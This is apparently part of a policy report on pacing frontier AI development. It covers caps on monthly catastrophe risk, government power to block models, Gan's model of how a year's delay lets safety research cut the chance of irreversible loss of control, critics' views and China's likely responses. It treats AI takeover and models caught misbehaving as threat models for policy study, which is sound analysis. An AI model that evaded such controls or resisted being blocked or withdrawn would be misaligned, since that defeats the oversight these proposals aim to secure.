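A cap on risk would limit danger directly, whereas the first two mechanisms limit speed in the hope of limiting danger. Outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate the existential risk from each company's plans, and the government would forbid any plan above a set level of risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of 1 percent a month for each company. If three companies ran at that limit for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent (a cumulative hazard of 3 × 0.01 × 18 = 0.54). The US aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

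Such a cap has an advantage over a fixed speed limit because it rewards safety as well as slowness. A company could meet it by switching to a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that it had caught misbehaving. It could also speed up again once it had good evidence that this was safe. But nobody can measure the risk. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. In August the project thought a cap on risk was probably the ideal system, if a government could run it well. By December it was arguing that such a cap was the wrong way to pace AI development at present, and it now prefers limits on computing power.

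Amodei would instead let the government block particular models. Axios reported in June that he wanted the government to have this power over dangerous releases, and his November outline extends it to training and internal use. He would require a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so young, but he would still rather give the decision to a government than to the company that profits from going ahead.

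Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further, and thinks a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and agrees that liability isn't enough by itself. That must be right for existential risk, since nobody could sue after the worst outcome.

### How much safety a year could buy

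None of this shows what people would gain from the extra time. Gan tries to work that out for a government that makes two promises. It will cap the monthly hazard rate, and it will not let any new level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival country might otherwise overtake it.

In the scenario described earlier, full-speed progress from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control. Gan sets the ceiling on the hazard rate at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each. At full speed, the hazard rate passes this ceiling after 13 months.

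Without any protection from safety research, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research lowers the hazard by a certain fraction each month, so it is convenient to count how often it has to halve it:

log₂(2.82 / 0.0492) = 5.84 halvings

If a company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.94 months in the scenario. The minimum time is therefore

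5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months

The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, which is enough if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. The 2.94 months also depend on that productivity, which nobody knows. If it is half the assumed value, the minimum rises to more than 34 months and the government can't keep both promises. Thirty months could be enough only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of the assumed value. Changing the order of the work can't lower this minimum, because the companies need the knowledge before the final model arrives and can't produce it any faster.

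Meeting that limit isn't sufficient, since a company that works only on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore considers a policy of learning first and developing later. For the first 12 months, companies put all their computing power into safety research and make no progress on capabilities. They then follow their original development path, a year late. Their computing power doubles every six months, so by then they have four times as much. Capabilities research that would have taken half of their computing power now takes an eighth, which leaves seven eighths for safety.

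This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the full assumed productivity, it is 2 percent. For productivity between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

Eight percent is a great improvement, but it is still a one-in-twelve chance of losing control for good. Customers also get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. It is hard to imagine a company surviving that without public money. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, it could achieve the same 8 percent risk with a smaller loss to customers. Companies would learn for seven and a half months and then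 keep serving customers with about two fifths of their computing power. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

A government with enough evidence to rule out low productivity in safety research can demand much less of companies and still reach the same level of risk.

### What the model can and can't support

Gan took the main inputs to the scenario from the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year it would take a rival to catch up. The project offered these judgements as examples, and Gan says they are not estimates. Gan also derived the productivity of safety research from one of the project's judgements. The model therefore shows what follows if the project is roughly right about how well safety research works, but it can't be evidence that the research works.

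Gan's conclusions about productivity don't depend on the full-speed risk being 75 percent. If it were 25, 10 or 5 percent and the government lowered its ceiling in proportion, the government would need the same number of halvings and the same time. The conclusions do depend on whether what people learn from today's models still protects them from later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value as AI improves, learning first keeps both promises only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think nothing like current techniques will control a superintelligence, would expect much more than half to be lost.

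When to slow down depends on the same question. Amodei and Bostrom both think that safety research is more productive with stronger models to study, which is a reason to wait. But stronger models are also more dangerous to run while people study them. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause with research moved to safety works best right at the start, even if the productivity of safety research triples by the end. Waiting is better only if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is also lost. The best time to begin is then a little after nine months, and the risk falls to 27 percent instead of 30. That is a small benefit, especially since a government could easily misjudge the moment and begin too late, and three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

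Gan also compared several ways of using the year under ten different assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 15 to 71 lower |
| 12-month pause, with research moved to safety | 21 to 68 lower |
| Only older models may do AI research | 36 lower to 12 higher |
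| Ceiling on monthly risk | 74 lower to 24 higher |

The first two rules help under every assumption because they put more computing power into safety early. Most of the delay from the last two comes late, when the models are most dangerous to run, so these rules can increase the risk if safety research achieves little. The rule on older models is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. That possible increase in risk is a reason to prefer limits on computing power, or at least to combine a waiting period with a requirement to spend more on safety.

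Gan assumes that companies obey, that somebody can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the final model exists. Gan also assumes a fixed deadline, although a real rival might speed up or slow down in response.

Slowing down looks far more valuable when society is willing to give up a great deal for it. A result in Gan's companion paper, Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute, seems to point the other way, since slowing capability research lowered the risk by at most one percentage point more than taking computing power from customers alone. But that paper limits how much service customers may lose, while the policy of learning first cuts off all their service for two and a half years.

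### Too little, or in the wrong hands

Many critics think the current proposals would barely slow AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the November essay. He thinks the driver should stop. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, waiting 14 days for each would delay that loss by 84 days. This is an overestimate because he assumes that research stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock account for continued research with the older model and find a delay of 37 days.

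Lifland is more positive about the 14 days, which he calls non-negligible and a useful way to practise. He objects to the larger plan, which seems to rely on a slowdown within the United States instead of the much longer international one he thinks is necessary. Larsen and Dean similarly think the year's delay from their own cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution will be enough.

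Other critics distrust the people making the proposals. The AI Daily Brief lists accusations made against the July statement, including regulatory capture, virtue signalling and asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. It concedes that all of the accusations have merit.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some mechanisms better than others. Waiting periods and limits on computing power restrict frontier companies but not smaller ones, which is the opposite of what a company usually wants from regulation. Compulsory audits and licensed testers favor large companies, which can afford them more easily. Any rule that slows every leading company equally also protects whichever is ahead. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of Amodei's November essay, according to Parekh, so investors evidently didn't expect its voluntary measures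 to cost it much. These are good reasons to let somebody other than the companies set the limits, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

The charge that companies could simply stop is harder to answer. Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should delay it whatever their rivals do, and objects that Anthropic will adopt only 14 days by itself while asking for 60 to 90 by law. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone gives up its lead to less careful ones. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a plan that partly answers this. One company would stop its frontier training on terms it defined, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It would risk a few months of its lead to find out whether its rivals meant what they said about wanting to slow down. Irving warns that even this is hard for a company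 to promise, because it would have to act on ambiguous signs of what the others were doing.

### Too much, too soon

People who favour faster progress worry that slowing down would sacrifice benefits such as the new cures and abundant robotic labour that Noahpinion mentions. The loss varies greatly between mechanisms. A waiting period leaves the newest model available, so the public loses only by getting its successors later. A minimum share of computing power for customers would at first give them more than the 45 percent that Gan assumes they get now. Stopping all services, as in Gan's safest policy, would be a large loss. wolajacy fears that a pause would scare off investors for good, but this concern is less serious for pacing than for a halt, because companies would still have better models to sell each year.

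Some supporters of rapid progress also want pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could lead to the kind of broad ban that Noahpinion's writers fear, so anyone who wants the benefits of AI soon has reason to avoid such an accident. The argument is plausible for accidents that people survive, although nobody can say how likely a ban would be.

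### How China might respond

Many critics object to slowing down mainly because China would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to close it if American companies halted. Chinese companies advance partly by training on the output of American models and using methods that Americans discovered, so slower progress in the United States slows China too. And if China can steal a superhuman model soon after an American company builds it, a slower pace with much better security could leave the United States further ahead.

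The Chinese government might slow its own companies, for the same reasons as the Americans. It might let them carry on, and the United States could then use up most of its lead before speeding up again. Or it might treat an American slowdown as a chance to overtake and spend far more, in which case the project would relax American limits. The incident hotline is a sign that the two governments can cooperate on AI safety, but reporting an accident doesn't set China back in the race, so the hotline is weak evidence of which response is likely.

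Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation. These aims partly conflict. The restrictions lengthen the US lead, which gives the United States more time to go slowly, but they also give China a reason to end the talks or demand better terms. For a slowdown of a few months, the lead probably matters more than cooperation. No lead would be long enough for a slowdown of many years, so that would require cooperation.

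### Is pacing still the continuing policy?

Many supporters of pacing would say that it is part of a better response. Carlsmith, for example, argues that safe development requires, among other things, the ability to hold capabilities back. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress, and he expects progress to seem fast even with pacing.

A better response differs from pacing in the purpose of the delay. A practical test is whether the measure would delay a model that had passed every safety check, as pacing would.

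| Measure | Would it delay a model that passed every check? | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators and compulsory tests | Only while testing lasts | Continuing |
| Power to block dangerous models | No | Continuing |
| OpenAI's pauses | No, they followed failures | Continuing |
| Cap on monthly risk | Only if the company's total risk was too high | Borderline |
| Waiting period before AI research | Yes | Pacing |
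| Limit on computing power for capabilities | Yes | Pacing |

Pacing is a departure from the continuing policy by this test, and Amodei left that policy in September. Most of what companies and governments have done still fits it. The exceptions are Anthropic's 14-day wait and its six-week delay. The AI Futures Project expects these to gain weeks and days.

The test has limits. A government that blocked every model until its developer could prove it safe would be imposing a halt, even though a safe model could in principle pass. A waiting period may also only keep AI from speeding up. In that case, someone who supports continuing because they are comfortable with today's speed has a reason to support the wait.

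At its strictest, pacing overlaps with a halt. Gan's safest policy begins with a year in which nobody makes AI more capable, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit could fall to zero if the evidence were bad enough. Pacing differs from a halt because development is planned to resume by a certain date, whether or not people have learned enough by then. The United States acting alone could pause for about a year. After that, it would have to resume with whatever safety progress it had made, unless it had used the time to agree with China on something like Plan A.
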